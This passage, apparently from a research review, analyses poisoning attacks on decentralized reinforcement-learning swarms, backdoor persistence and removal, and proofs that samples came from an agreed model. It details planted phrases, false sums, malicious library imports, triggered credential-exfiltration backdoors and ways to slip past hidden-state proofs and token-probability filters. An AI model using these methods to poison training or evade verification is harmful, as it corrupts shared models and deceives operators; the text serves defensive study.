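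The fixed phrase was "Hail to the Thief", the title of a Radiohead album, used as a harmless stand-in for something worse. In roughly the first 15 iterations, honest models often produced openings that were a word or two off from the phrase. Blagoev and colleagues write that an attacker can poison more than 60 per cent of honest completions within 20 iterations. In a summary on Gensyn's blog, they describe near-complete propagation in the same 20 iterations, which is more than the paper supports.

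In the arithmetic attack, the malicious samples contained the false sum but kept the other calculations intact, so the final answer was still correct. Honest models that learnt the false sum sometimes got the final answer wrong. In one example, a model worked out that 2 + 2 = 5, used the 5 in the next step and arrived at a wrong total. Accuracy on held-out questions that call for this sum dropped significantly. Honest nodes therefore lost some reward by learning the false sum, whereas they lose almost none by learning an irrelevant phrase. The 90 per cent success rate is also a strict count, because Blagoev and colleagues counted the attack as failed when a model wrote that 2 + 2 = 3, although the model had clearly learnt to get the sum wrong.

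The count for the code attack probably understates the risk. The library offered basic arithmetic functions, and an attacker who owned such a library could make it harmful after other people had started using the trained model. Honest models often imported the library but then solved the problem without it or called a function it did not contain, and Blagoev and colleagues counted both cases as failures. But Python runs a library's code as soon as a program imports it, so an import alone could do harm. This attack also had the most visible side effect, a significant fall in the honest nodes' rewards during training. The rewards fell only slightly with the inserted phrase, and Blagoev and colleagues have no firm explanation for the difference.

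The length attack aims to make the model more expensive to run, and it needs no foreign text. Because the reward does not depend on length, the attacker can share the longest correct answers that the trained model itself produces. When Blagoev and colleagues switched the attacks between horizontal and vertical sharing, the length attack became much stronger under horizontal sharing, while the phrase and code attacks performed about the same. They did not switch the arithmetic attack, which depends on choosing suitable questions. The runs capped prompt and answer together at 1,024 tokens, and raising the cap to 1,280 or 1,536 did not make the answers much longer.

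### Larger models, fewer attackers and hidden answers

With models of 3 billion parameters, the success rate passed 50 per cent after 20 iterations, but most attacks took longer to succeed than with the smaller models. Blagoev and colleagues attribute the delay to better honest completions, which fits the calculation above. The code attack did no better than with the smaller models, but the length attack had a much greater effect, perhaps because larger models are better able to write long reasoning.

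When Blagoev and colleagues lowered the attacker's share, the phrase attack under horizontal sharing failed at very low shares, but the arithmetic attack under vertical sharing lost very little effectiveness. They conclude that vertical sharing is easier to attack with few nodes. This is plausible, but the two attacks also differ in the behaviour they plant. A false sum comes up only in questions that need it, and the attacker can choose those questions. The phrase has to displace the usual opening of every answer while competing with honest completions for the same prompts.

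Timing may also explain the horizontal failure. With one poisoned completion among 12, the combined push starts at 0.28, not much below the 0.43 for three, but it falls to about 0.06 once two thirds of the honest completions are correct. The push may therefore become too weak before an attacker with a small share can make the phrase common.

An operator might try to stop attackers by giving contributors the questions without the answers. Blagoev and colleagues tested this with the phrase attack under horizontal sharing and the length attack under vertical sharing. The attacker generated several solutions to each question and took the most common answer as correct. Both attacks worked as well as they had with the answers. The attacker's guesses should also improve during training, because it can use the model the swarm is training. But the test used fairly easy questions. On questions the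 model usually gets wrong, a majority vote would often choose a wrong answer, and the poisoned completion would then earn no reward.

None of these runs used a model larger than 3 billion parameters or lasted more than 100 iterations, so they don't show how well the attacks would work against a model the size of INTELLECT-2 or over the thousands of rounds that SAPO's nodes trained for. In the basic attack runs, honest nodes accepted everything they received. Blagoev and colleagues also tested two filters, one based on token probabilities and one on a judge model, but they didn't test defenders that changed their rules in response to an attack or attackers that tried to get around a filter.

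### Why staying close to the original model did not help

GRPO has an optional penalty for drifting away from the original model. It is called a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Blagoev and colleagues repeated the phrase attack with the penalty at weights of 0.01 and 0.1. It gave minimal protection, even though the original model would almost never write the planted phrase, and it harmed learning in runs without an attacker.

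They do not explain why, but the arithmetic of GRPO suggests an answer. With the form of the penalty that Shao and colleagues introduced together with GRPO, a token in a completion is trained as if its advantage were

$$\hat{A}-\beta\left(1-\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, $\pi$ is the token's current probability and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under the original model. At the start the two probabilities are equal and the penalty is zero. As the phrase becomes more common, the ratio approaches zero, but the reduction can never exceed $\beta$. In a group with three poisoned completions and nine failed honest ones, a weight of 0.1 lowers the poisoned completions' advantage from 1.73 to 1.63 at most. A weight of 0.01 lowers it to 1.72.

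The penalty also makes the ordinary openings that the phrase displaces more probable, and its effect on each one grows as they become rarer. But the model then has fewer of them to learn from, so the total effect stays on the order of $\beta$. At a weight of 0.1, the reduction would cancel a poisoned completion's advantage only if about 99 per cent of the group were correct. By then, the phrase could have been established for many iterations.

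A much larger penalty weight would suppress the phrase more strongly, but the penalty applies equally to every token whose probability has risen. A model also moves away from the original when it learns to use the answer markers or a better way to solve a problem. This would explain why the penalty slowed honest learning while doing little to stop the attack.

### Share or absolute number

Honest nodes that join an open swarm dilute an attacker's samples, which helps if poisoning requires a certain share of the samples. If it requires a certain number instead, an attacker with a fixed output is as dangerous in a large swarm as in a small one.

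The largest experiments on this question come from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Here, the behaviour was producing gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

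The same pattern appeared when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model with 8 billion parameters on example answers. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their share more fully, in 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters. Its backdoor made the model carry out a hidden action when the date reached a chosen year. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49 per cent of the data, and it became common from about 1,000. Near this boundary, four runs with the same data but different random seeds had success rates between 23 and 99.7 per cent.

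The share of poisoned examples still affected how well the behaviour stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 successfully poisoned models showed the behaviour on at most 2 per cent of prompts without the trigger, compared with only seven of 27 when poisoned examples were in the majority.

There is less evidence from reinforcement learning. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, report that about 200 poisoned prompts were enough to implant a backdoor during GRPO training, regardless of dataset size, compared with about 50 examples in supervised fine-tuning.

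The thresholds of 200, 250 and 750 come from different models, behaviours and definitions of success, so none is a general minimum. All three concern behaviours with a trigger. Clean data hardly ever contain the trigger, so they do not show the model how else to respond to it. This may be why adding more clean data helps so little.

Poison without a trigger has to compete with correct examples of the same thing. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models on mixtures of true and false statements about the same facts. With 10 per cent false statements, the models preferred the falsehood in 5 to 9 per cent of cases. This rose to between 27 and 33 per cent when half the statements were false, and to more than 55 per cent when at least nine in ten were. A small minority of samples was far less effective than in the backdoor experiments. But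 every run had the same length, so a higher share also meant a larger number of false statements, and the results don't separate the two effects. The models' preferences also tended to flip abruptly after long stable periods, much as they would if the score for the falsehood rose steadily until it passed the score for the truth.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, counted false statements per fact instead. After training on 1,000 statements naming a false capital for a country, eight models favoured the false capital on 95.8 to 100 per cent of direct questions. But when the models' yes-or-no answers were used to guide choices in a guessing game about the same capitals, the false capital came up only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after matched training on true statements. A high attack success rate on one kind of question may therefore overstate how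 much a false belief affects other tasks. This applies to the false sum in *Hail to the Thief*, but less to the inserted phrase, because there the text itself is the harm.

The share of corrupted data does appear to matter for general damage to a model, as opposed to a planted behaviour. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a controlled fraction of the text in pretraining runs and measured how well the models predicted clean text. The loss of quality grew roughly as a power of the corrupted fraction. They used larger fractions than backdoor studies do and did not test for any specific behaviour.

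### How far the pretraining results apply to a swarm

In pretraining, every document contributes to the update, but in GRPO a completion's influence depends on the group it belongs to. A thousand poisoned completions would have no effect on the model if every completion in their groups were correct. Estimating the effect of poisoning in GRPO therefore requires the rewards of the other completions in each group, as well as the number of poisoned samples.

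The attacks in *Hail to the Thief* also have no artificial trigger. The phrase competes with honest completions for the same prompt, so the share should matter, and under horizontal sharing it did. The false sum depends on a particular kind of question, which works a little like a trigger, and lowering the share made little difference to it. These results fit the evidence from other kinds of training, but two attacks under different sharing schemes are not enough to establish a rule.

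The experiments also do not show how few samples a swarm attack needs. The malicious node sent 96 completions per iteration, or 1,920 after 20 iterations and 3,840 after 40. Souly and colleagues tested poisoned batches in which 10 to 50 per cent of the samples were malicious, a range that includes the four-node swarm, where a quarter of every batch was poisoned. They found that an attack needs more poisoned samples in total when each poisoned batch contains a higher share of them. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, however many poisoned samples each update contains. Spreading the same number of samples over more iterations might therefore have worked better, or fewer samples might have been enough, unless the honest nodes had become too good at the task in the meantime.

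Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened their backdoors, and that those planted in pretraining did not survive later fine-tuning. These findings are less reassuring for a swarm, because its reinforcement learning already comes late in training, so less training may follow to weaken a planted behaviour. An attacker who stays in the swarm can also keep sending new samples.

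A low share of poisoned samples can also add up to a large number over a long run. In SAPO's most successful setup, each node trained on 32 external completions per round for 2,000 rounds. If 1 per cent of them had been poisoned, each node would have trained on about 640 poisoned completions. That is more than the 250 documents that were enough in pretraining, but fewer than the 750 examples below which models never learned the hidden action. Nobody has measured the corresponding threshold for completions shared in a swarm, so 1 per cent cannot be assumed safe.

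## How poisoned behaviour spreads between honest nodes and how it is removed

An honest node that has learnt a planted behaviour writes it into its own completions and shares them with its peers. Suppose that an attacker supplies 25 per cent of the pool and that honest models show the behaviour in 60 per cent of their completions, a level that Blagoev and colleagues saw within 20 iterations. The poisoned share of the whole pool is then

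$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.60 = 0.70$$

In this hypothetical example, almost two thirds of the poisoned completions come from honest nodes. If the attacker left at that point, 60 per cent of the remaining completions would still show the poisoned behaviour.

### Which behaviours honest nodes pass on

Useful habits spread through the same channel, as the answer format did in the early SAPO experiments by Amico and colleagues. But correct formatting has an advantage over a stray phrase, because a program can only credit an answer it can parse.

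The arithmetic of GRPO shows why this matters. Let $f$ be the share of completions in a group that carry a behaviour, $a$ the success rate of those completions and $b$ the success rate of the others. If all completions are equally long, the push towards the behaviour is proportional to

$$\frac{f(1-f)(a-b)}{\sigma}$$

An attacker's completions are always correct, so $a$ exceeds $b$ and the behaviour spreads. When honest nodes write the phrase, it barely affects their success, so $a$ and $b$ are about equal and the push is close to zero. By this calculation, honest copies do little to speed up the spread, but nothing removes the phrase after the attacker leaves. A false sum makes some answers wrong, so training would gradually remove it, though more slowly if it were very common. If 90 per cent of completions contained the false sum, about 28 per cent of groups of 12 would have it in every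 completion and offer no better alternative to learn from.

In some swarms, honest nodes could still spread a poisoned phrase they have learned. If correct completions are shorter than wrong ones, GRPO's averaging over length gives their tokens more weight, which slightly reinforces the phrase. A node that trains directly on a peer's correct answer, as in Liu and colleagues' rule of borrowing after failure, also learns any phrase that comes with it. Blagoev and colleagues' experiments cannot separate these effects from direct poisoning, because every honest node also trained on the attacker's completions.

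Better evidence on second-hand spread comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) poisoned 2 per cent of the examples for an 8-billion-parameter model, then had it answer ordinary questions and counted how many answers contained the poison. With conventional attacks, usually fewer than 0.5 per cent did. These attacks tie the behaviour to a trigger or a narrow topic, and fewer than one in 400 ordinary questions touched on the topics Liang and colleagues examined.

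They then inserted the poison into answers to unrelated questions. Poison inserted at random positions reappeared in 40 to 67 per cent of the generated answers, depending on the task. Poison inserted at the very start reappeared in at most 1.3 per cent, which is close to what simple imitation of the training data would produce. Blagoev and colleagues also put their phrase at the start, but it came to appear in almost every completion, probably because reward training kept increasing its probability.

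In a swarm, honest nodes would therefore seldom pass on a behaviour with a rare trigger, but their peers would also have little chance of noticing it in the shared samples.

### When a filter blames the wrong node

Once the shared model has learnt the behaviour, an honest node's poisoned completion is a genuine output of the agreed model, so a generation check correctly accepts it. A content check may still reject it and attribute the poison to the honest node. In the 70 per cent example, with 96 completions per node, a search for the phrase would flag about 58 from each honest node, so an attacker could blend in by poisoning only 58 of its own.

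Blagoev and colleagues had a related problem with the length attack. Their check on token probabilities could not stop it because the attack's samples came from the trained model itself. An inserted phrase is improbable at first, but such a check finds it harder to detect as the model learns the phrase. Filters therefore work best before honest nodes learn the behaviour, and a penalty based only on a node's current output may punish honest nodes that learned it from poisoned samples.

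### How long bad samples have an effect

Because grail-v0 trains on samples before validators have finished checking them, Templar Research accepts that a cheat can affect one six-minute window of training. Its 100-window run included roughly 320 updates, or about three per window. At the end of the window, the trainer publishes a new checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights), which honest miners use to generate their next samples.

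A cheating miner is limited to one window only if validators catch it immediately, but they check only a sample of miners and completions. If they had a one-in-five chance of catching the miner in each window, it would influence five windows on average, or about 16 updates over half an hour. If its poisoned completions pass every check, nothing limits how many windows they influence. Catching the miner also does not reverse earlier updates, and Templar Research describes penalties for miners but no procedure for returning to an earlier checkpoint. INTELLECT-2 avoided the risk from late detection by training only on files that had already passed validation.

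In SAPO, each node decides what to accept, and the swarm has no common checkpoint to return to. Suppose that one of eight nodes is malicious and that every node takes four of the 28 rollouts its peers offer. The chance that a given node draws at least one of the attacker's four rollouts is

$$1-\binom{24}{4}\Big/\binom{28}{4}\approx 0.48$$

per round, and about 96 per cent after five rounds. Discarding empty rollouts from honest peers would raise these figures further. A node can restore its own old weights, but it then returns to a swarm whose other members may still be sharing the behaviour.

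### Whether further training removes a planted behaviour

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested whether clean training removes a backdoor from programming models that would upload a file of credentials whenever a particular comment appeared in the code. They first fine-tuned the models on clean examples for 3,000 updates, then trained them with GRPO on clean tasks for 150 steps. They also tested a hardened backdoor, which an attacker had trained to survive later fine-tuning. Before this clean training, the ordinary backdoor succeeded 100 per cent of the time at every model size.

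| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary backdoor: after fine-tuning / after GRPO | Hardened backdoor: after fine-tuning / after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% / 7% | 21% / 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% / 20% | 74% / 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% / 8% | 37% / 36% |

Fine-tuning greatly weakened the ordinary backdoor, but GRPO barely changed what remained. Success rates were measured on 100 test prompts, so the small changes during GRPO could easily be due to chance. When the trigger was placed as early as possible, the ordinary backdoor's success rate in the largest model rose from 6 to 12 per cent during GRPO. Zhan and colleagues do not know why it rose or whether it would do so again.

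Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found even greater persistence. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of a 4-billion-parameter model's pretraining text. The poisoned documents stated, in ordinary prose, that certain file paths called for a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program. After clean fine-tuning, the model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0 per cent of triggered prompts. After further safety training and GRPO, the figure was 92.7 per cent. With a rare string of characters as the trigger instead of a file path, it was 10.5 per cent.

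These results differ from those of Souly and colleagues, whose pretraining backdoors did not survive fine-tuning. The design of the poison may explain part of the difference. Hu and colleagues found that documents stating the rule generally worked much better than imitation conversations demonstrating it. The poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, so a normal quality test would not have exposed the backdoor.

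GRPO's weak effect on these backdoors is expected, because it trains on completions that the model generates, and prompts without the trigger do not bring out the behaviour, so there is nothing to penalise. A swarm that only continues with clean reinforcement learning therefore cannot count on losing a backdoor. It is more likely to unlearn errors that reduce reward. In Blagoev and colleagues' runs with a judge model, honest nodes began to unlearn the false sum after about 50 iterations.

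### Going back and retraining

Rollback restores a checkpoint from before the first poisoned update and loses all the useful training since then. A node cannot safely choose that checkpoint from the model's outputs alone, and the date of the first poisoned sample is a safer guide. The planted token's score may have been rising for many iterations before the phrase appeared in the outputs, so a checkpoint that seems clean may already be close to producing it.

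The node could then repeat the training without the attacker's samples. Under horizontal sharing, it must recalculate the advantages, because removing completions changes the group mean. In a group with three poisoned completions, three correct honest ones and six honest failures, removing the poisoned completions raises the advantage of each correct honest one from 1 to 1.41. If all nine honest completions had failed, the group would have no training value after the removal. The remaining samples also become more off-policy during the repeat, because later versions of the model generated many of them.

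Excluding the attacker may still leave most of the poison in the data. In the 70 per cent example, the attacker wrote only 36 per cent of the poisoned completions and honest nodes wrote the rest. In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers when only some of the bad samples had been discovered. Retraining on everything except the known bad samples brought the corruption back, especially when the bad samples shared a simple pattern such as a trigger, because a few undiscovered examples were enough to teach the pattern again.

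Once someone has recognised a fixed phrase, a search can find almost every copy of it, whoever sent it. It is harder to find every false step or needlessly long argument, so a cautious node would also exclude samples from honest peers that had trained on the attacker's text. In the SAPO example above, this would soon exclude nearly every peer.

### Unlearning with incomplete knowledge

Unlearning modifies the trained model instead of repeating the training. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes one approach for models that summarise text. It updates the weights for at most 50 steps to make the detected poisoned samples less probable. Every ten steps, it tests the model on 500 clean examples and restores the previous checkpoint if quality has dropped below 95 per cent of its original level. Using this method on a whole poisoned completion from a swarm would also make the correct reasoning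 around the planted phrase less probable. A node that knows the phrase could limit the update to its tokens.

Removing poisoned behaviour can fail even when all the poisoned data is known. *MUBox* (2025) compared unlearning methods on image classifiers whose poisoned training data was known. In tests with falsified labels, two methods preserved the model's general performance but removed almost nothing it had learnt from the poisoned data. Another made the model assign every image to the same class.

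Removal is harder when some of the bad samples haven't been found. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing methods for correcting corrupted training deteriorate rapidly when they have fewer than 80 per cent of the bad samples. The attacker's 36 per cent in the swarm example is far below that. Schoepf and colleagues found that most methods worked only for particular kinds of corruption or when particular proportions of the bad samples were known. Their own method adds neurons to the network, steers the corruption into them and then switches them off. It performed well when anywhere from 10 to 100 per cent of the bad samples were known, but they tested it only on image classifiers.

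A node that has kept none of the original samples can instead try to correct its weights using a small set of similar bad examples. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) estimate such a correction in *Subtract the Corruption*, and report that it nearly eliminated backdoor triggers with little damage to the model. A node could write the examples itself if it knew the planted phrase, but not if nobody had noticed the behaviour.

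Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried to remove backdoors without knowing their triggers. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to adopt a second, known backdoor, then to ignore it. In 115 experiments, adding the second backdoor erased about 56 per cent of the original ones. In some of the other cases, the old trigger set off the new behaviour. Unlearning the known backdoor then reduced the original's success rate to below 5 per cent in 35 of 40 runs. The method was less effective against several backdoors planted together, and traces of the original trigger remained in the model's internal activity. This is the most relevant unlearning result for a swarm node because it concerns a language model and an unknown attack. But all these backdoors had triggers, so the experiments do not show whether the method would remove a habit that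 appears in every answer.

### What a node must record

A node can date or trace an attack only if it kept the right records while training. SAPO's bundles omit the sender, the round and the version of the sender's model, so the receiver has to record the first two itself and ask the sender for the third. All three are easier to establish in grail-v0, where each miner uses a known checkpoint and uploads to its own storage area in a numbered window.

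| Record | Use after an attack |
|---|---|
| Sender | Find other samples from the same source |
| Round or window | Date the first poisoned sample and choose a checkpoint |
| Version of the sender's model | Test whether that model could plausibly have written the text |
| Full text, question and reference answer | Search for the behaviour and recalculate rewards |
| Samples used in each update, in order | Identify affected updates and repeat the training |
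| Regular checkpoints of the node's own model | Roll back |

The model version also helps identify which peer inserted the phrase. In a homogeneous swarm, a node can load old checkpoints and calculate how probable the phrase was when each peer sent it. If the phrase was almost impossible under the round 3 model, its appearance in that round suggests that the peer inserted it, but the same phrase in round 40 may be an honest output. This method rarely works in a heterogeneous swarm, where the receiver has to rely on the order in which samples arrived.

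The training samples take up little space. A SAPO node that trained on 64 completions per round for 2,000 rounds would store 128,000 completions. At two kilobytes each, they would take up about 256 megabytes, compared with roughly a gigabyte for a single checkpoint of a model with half a billion parameters. A node could therefore keep every sample it trained on and save its weights less often, provided it still had a checkpoint from before the attack.

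## Checking that a sample came from the agreed model

In a generation check, a validator runs a finished completion through the weights the contributor was supposed to use and compares the results with what the contributor reported. This can catch fakes, such as text from a smaller model, but it does not assess whether the reasoning in the text is sound.

### Why checking costs less than generating

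A language model generates text one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For each token, the processor has to read all the model's weights from memory. A model with 32 billion parameters at two bytes each has 64 gigabytes of weights, so generating a single completion of 1,000 tokens means reading 64 gigabytes 1,000 times. The arithmetic for each token takes much less time than the reading, so most of the processor sits idle.

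A validator already has the whole text, so it can feed the prompt and completion into the model together and compute the internal values for every position in one parallel pass, reading the weights only once. This takes about as much arithmetic as generating the text. Jaghouar and colleagues report that INTELLECT-2's validators could check completions up to 100 times faster than workers generated them. The advantage is probably smaller against a worker that generates many completions side by side, because each reading of the weights then serves all of them.

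*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol for checking text that strangers' machines generate. Checking takes much less computation than generating the text, though the paper's figures disagree on how much less. It claims that verification takes about 1 per cent as much computation as generation and reports a measured average of 0.78 per cent. But its breakdown for a model with 7 billion parameters lists 33 milliseconds for the parallel verification pass and 1,278 for generation, which is 2.6 per cent.

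### Why two honest machines disagree

An exact comparison of internal values fails because computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. For example, a machine that keeps four significant digits gets 1,000 if it adds 0.4 to 1,000 twice, because it rounds down each time. If it adds the two 0.4s together first, the total is 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) explains that graphics processors of different designs often add the same numbers in different orders, and so get different results from the same program.

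Generation checks usually compare hidden states. A hidden state is the list of numbers, called activations, that a model computes at each position in the text, and the last one determines the probabilities for the next token. Wang and colleagues ran the same 7-billion-parameter model on an Apple M4 and on an Nvidia RTX 5090. Of the 1,024 activations compared, only 87 were identical, but 802 were close by their measure. They then replaced the model on the Nvidia card with a quantised copy, which stores its weights less precisely to save memory and time. With that copy, only seven activations were identical and 201 were close. A validator that required identical activations would reject both Nvidia runs, but one that allows small differences can distinguish the original model from the quantised copy.

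### How TOPLOC works

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, designed a compact proof that tolerates such differences, and INTELLECT-2 used it to check its workers. The procedure is as follows:

1. As it generates text, the worker captures the activations of the model's final layer. For Llama 3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, these take up 262 kilobytes for every 32 tokens.
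2. From each stretch of 32 tokens, the worker keeps only the activations with the largest absolute values, 128 of them according to Wang and colleagues. Large activations vary least between machines.
3. The worker encodes the positions and values of these activations as a polynomial and sends its coefficients, which take up 258 bytes.
4. The validator runs the finished text through its own copy of the model in one pass and finds the largest activations itself.
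5. The validator evaluates the worker's polynomial at those positions and checks that the results agree with its own values, within set tolerances.

With a polynomial, the worker doesn't have to send the positions. If there were only two activations, 10 at position 3 and 20 at position 8, the line $y=2x+4$ would pass through both points. The worker would send 2 and 4, and the validator would recover the values by substituting 3 and 8 for $x$. A polynomial with 128 coefficients does the same for 128 activations. The worker keeps each coefficient to two bytes by calculating with remainders after division by a chosen number, the modulus. The coefficients take 256 bytes and the modulus takes two, for a total of 258.

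If the worker ran a different model, the largest activations will mostly be at different positions. The validator then evaluates the polynomial at positions the worker never encoded and gets arbitrary numbers. Rounding can move a few activations into or out of the top 128 even when the worker ran the agreed model, so the validator has to allow for some mismatches.

Ong and colleagues detected every unauthorised change to the model, prompt or numerical precision in their tests, with no false alarms. A large run needs a very low rate of false alarms. INTELLECT-2 trained on 4,096 completions per step, so a check with a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would have rejected about four honest completions per step. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 4,096, or one per step, a tester would need about 12,300 honest completions without a false alarm.

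Creating the proofs slowed INTELLECT-2's workers by only about 1 per cent. The workers built each proof on the CPU while the GPU kept generating samples.

### What else INTELLECT-2 checked

A valid proof does not show that the worker let the model finish its answer. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore accepted a completion only if it reached the maximum length or ended with the model's end-of-text token. In the second case, the model also had to give that token a probability above 0.1. A worker that cut off the answer in the middle of a calculation would fail, because the model would rarely end there.

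A cheat can still pass the threshold while ending samples early more often than the model would. Where the model gives the end-of-text token a probability of 0.15, an honest worker continues 85 per cent of the time, but a cheat can stop every time. The check can also reject honest work, because an honest worker will occasionally stop where the probability is only 0.05.

Another check examines the probability of each token in the completion under the agreed model. When that model wrote the text, most tokens have probabilities near 1, and lower probabilities become steadily rarer. Jaghouar and colleagues expect text from a smaller model to show a second peak near 0, from tokens that the agreed model would almost never have chosen.

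INTELLECT-2 selected each worker's questions with this seed:

$$\text{seed}=\text{node address}\times\text{step}+\text{number of submissions so far in this step}$$

However, the seed did not determine the answers, so a worker could generate several completions for a question and upload the one it preferred. All of them would have valid proofs.

The remaining checks covered the file format and the bounds on reported rewards and advantages. Bounds catch absurd values, such as a reward of 1,000, but not a reward of 1 for a wrong answer.

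### The grail proof

For grail-v0, Templar Research developed a smaller proof based on the same idea. The miner condenses the hidden state at a token into a single four-byte number, or sketch, whereas TOPLOC uses about eight bytes per token. It does this in three steps:

1. It selects the 32 activations with the largest absolute values.
2. It replaces each activation with a whole number from −15 to 15, which records the sign and a size bucket. The buckets are logarithmic, so they get wider as activations get larger. A small percentage error then rarely moves an activation into another bucket.
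3. It multiplies each bucket number $b_i$ by a random coefficient $r_i$ between −127 and 127 and adds up the products:

$$s=\sum_{i=1}^{32} r_i b_i$$

The coefficients come from a shared source of randomness that the validator can verify. The validator computes the same sum with its own copy of the model and accepts the miner's sketch if the two are close enough. The tolerance is 50 for early tokens and grows for later ones, where rounding differences have had longer to accumulate. The sketches have to match at all 16 positions the validator tests in a completion.

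Templar Research calculates how hard it would be to forge a proof by guessing. The largest possible sum is 32 × 15 × 127 = 60,960, so a sketch can take 121,921 values from −60,960 to 60,960. With a tolerance of 100, the validator accepts 201 of them. The chance of guessing all 16 sketches is then

$$\left(\frac{201}{121{,}921}\right)^{16}\approx 2^{-148}$$

or 148 bits of security, above the 128 bits that Templar Research cites as the cryptographic standard.

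This calculation assumes that every sum is equally likely. In fact, positive and negative products largely cancel, so sums of 32 terms cluster around zero, much as the total of many dice clusters around its average. A forger should therefore always submit zero. If all coefficients and all bucket numbers are equally likely, the standard deviation of the sum is

$$\sqrt{32\times\frac{255^2-1}{12}\times\frac{31^2-1}{12}}\approx 3{,}725$$

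and, treating the sum as normally distributed, the chance that it lies within 100 of zero is about 2.2 per cent. That is 13 times the chance in the original calculation. The real distribution of the bucket numbers depends on the model, so the table gives estimates for three cases.

| Assumption | Chance of passing at one position | Security over 16 positions |
|---|---|---|
| All sums equally likely (Templar Research) | 0.16% | 148 bits |
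| Estimate: every bucket number is 15 or −15 | 1.3% | about 101 bits |
| Estimate: all bucket numbers equally likely | 2.2% | about 89 bits |
| Estimate: every bucket number is 5 or −5 | 3.9% | about 75 bits |

The proof therefore probably provides well under 128 bits of security, but blind guessing is still impractical. Even at 75 bits, a forger would succeed about once in 40 sextillion attempts, and each failed attempt that a validator checks leads to a ban.

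A miner that runs a similar model that needs less compute is much more likely to pass than one that guesses blindly, because its activations are nearly right. If one of the 32 activations falls into a neighbouring bucket, the sum changes by that activation's coefficient, which is within the tolerance of 100 about 79 per cent of the time. If one activation shifted like this at each of the 16 positions, the miner would pass only about 2 per cent of the time. The test is very sensitive to small differences, so an honest machine would also fail if its rounding errors often moved activations between buckets. Templar Research reports that false alarms are "essentially nonexistent", which suggests that the buckets are wide enough for the hardware its miners use.

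### Two frauds that hidden-state proofs missed

The grail-v0 miners who used a smaller model or edited the opening tokens of their completions could still attach valid proofs.

Both frauds exploit the parallel pass that lets a validator check samples with little compute. A model computes hidden states for any text it receives, so a miner can run someone else's text through the agreed model and obtain exactly the hidden states that the validator will compute. If the smaller model needs a tenth of the compute of honest generation, and the extra pass needs a hundredth, the miner saves 89 per cent. The perfect accuracy measured by Ong and colleagues does not rule this out, because they tested for changes to the model, the prompt and the precision, and here the hidden states come from the agreed model.

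Templar Research added a test of the tokens themselves. For each token in a completion, the validator computes the probability that the agreed model would have produced it. Templar Research tried several ways to summarise these probabilities, including measures of how lopsided or two-peaked they were, and found most of them too noisy. The most reliable summaries were the 10th percentile (the value that a tenth of the probabilities fall below) and, in harder cases, the median.

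The 10th percentile works well because two models agree on most tokens. For example, almost any model would follow "The cost of two laptops" with "is". A smaller model might write a completion in which 85 per cent of the tokens are similar to the agreed model's choices, while the agreed model would give the other 15 per cent almost no probability. The median would hardly change, but the 10th percentile would drop to almost zero.

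The validator calculates the statistics once for the whole completion and once for its beginning, to help detect edited openings. Five altered tokens make up less than 2 per cent of a 300-token completion, too few to affect its 10th percentile, but 17 per cent of the first 30 tokens.

An attacker could get a poisoned completion past the test by putting a five-token phrase in the middle of the reasoning, outside the opening window, where it would affect neither result. The test is better suited to catching miners who cheat for pay, because they save little by using a smaller model for only a few tokens.

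Templar Research acknowledges that it has not formally ruled out other shortcuts, such as speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them. Done correctly, this produces the same distribution of text as the large model alone. A miner that accepted too many drafts would save more computation, and its text would be harder to distinguish from honest output than text from the small model alone.

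### Requiring every token to be plausible

Blagoev and colleagues tested their own attacks against a check that is stricter about individual tokens. Their nodes generated text by drawing each token from the model's 50 most probable choices, so an honest completion should contain no token outside the top 50. A receiving node can confirm this in one pass. They call this check the logit defence, after the scores from which a model computes its probabilities.

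The defence stopped the inserted phrase and the imported code library. The model was very unlikely to write the phrase, so at least one of the phrase's tokens fell outside the top 50. Because nodes rejected completions containing the phrase from the start, their models never learnt it, and it stayed improbable.

The false sum passed the check. After "2 + 2 =", 4 is by far the most likely token, but 5 is also a number and is easily among the model's 50 most likely tokens. Training then made 5 even more likely. The length attack, which used the model's own text, also passed.

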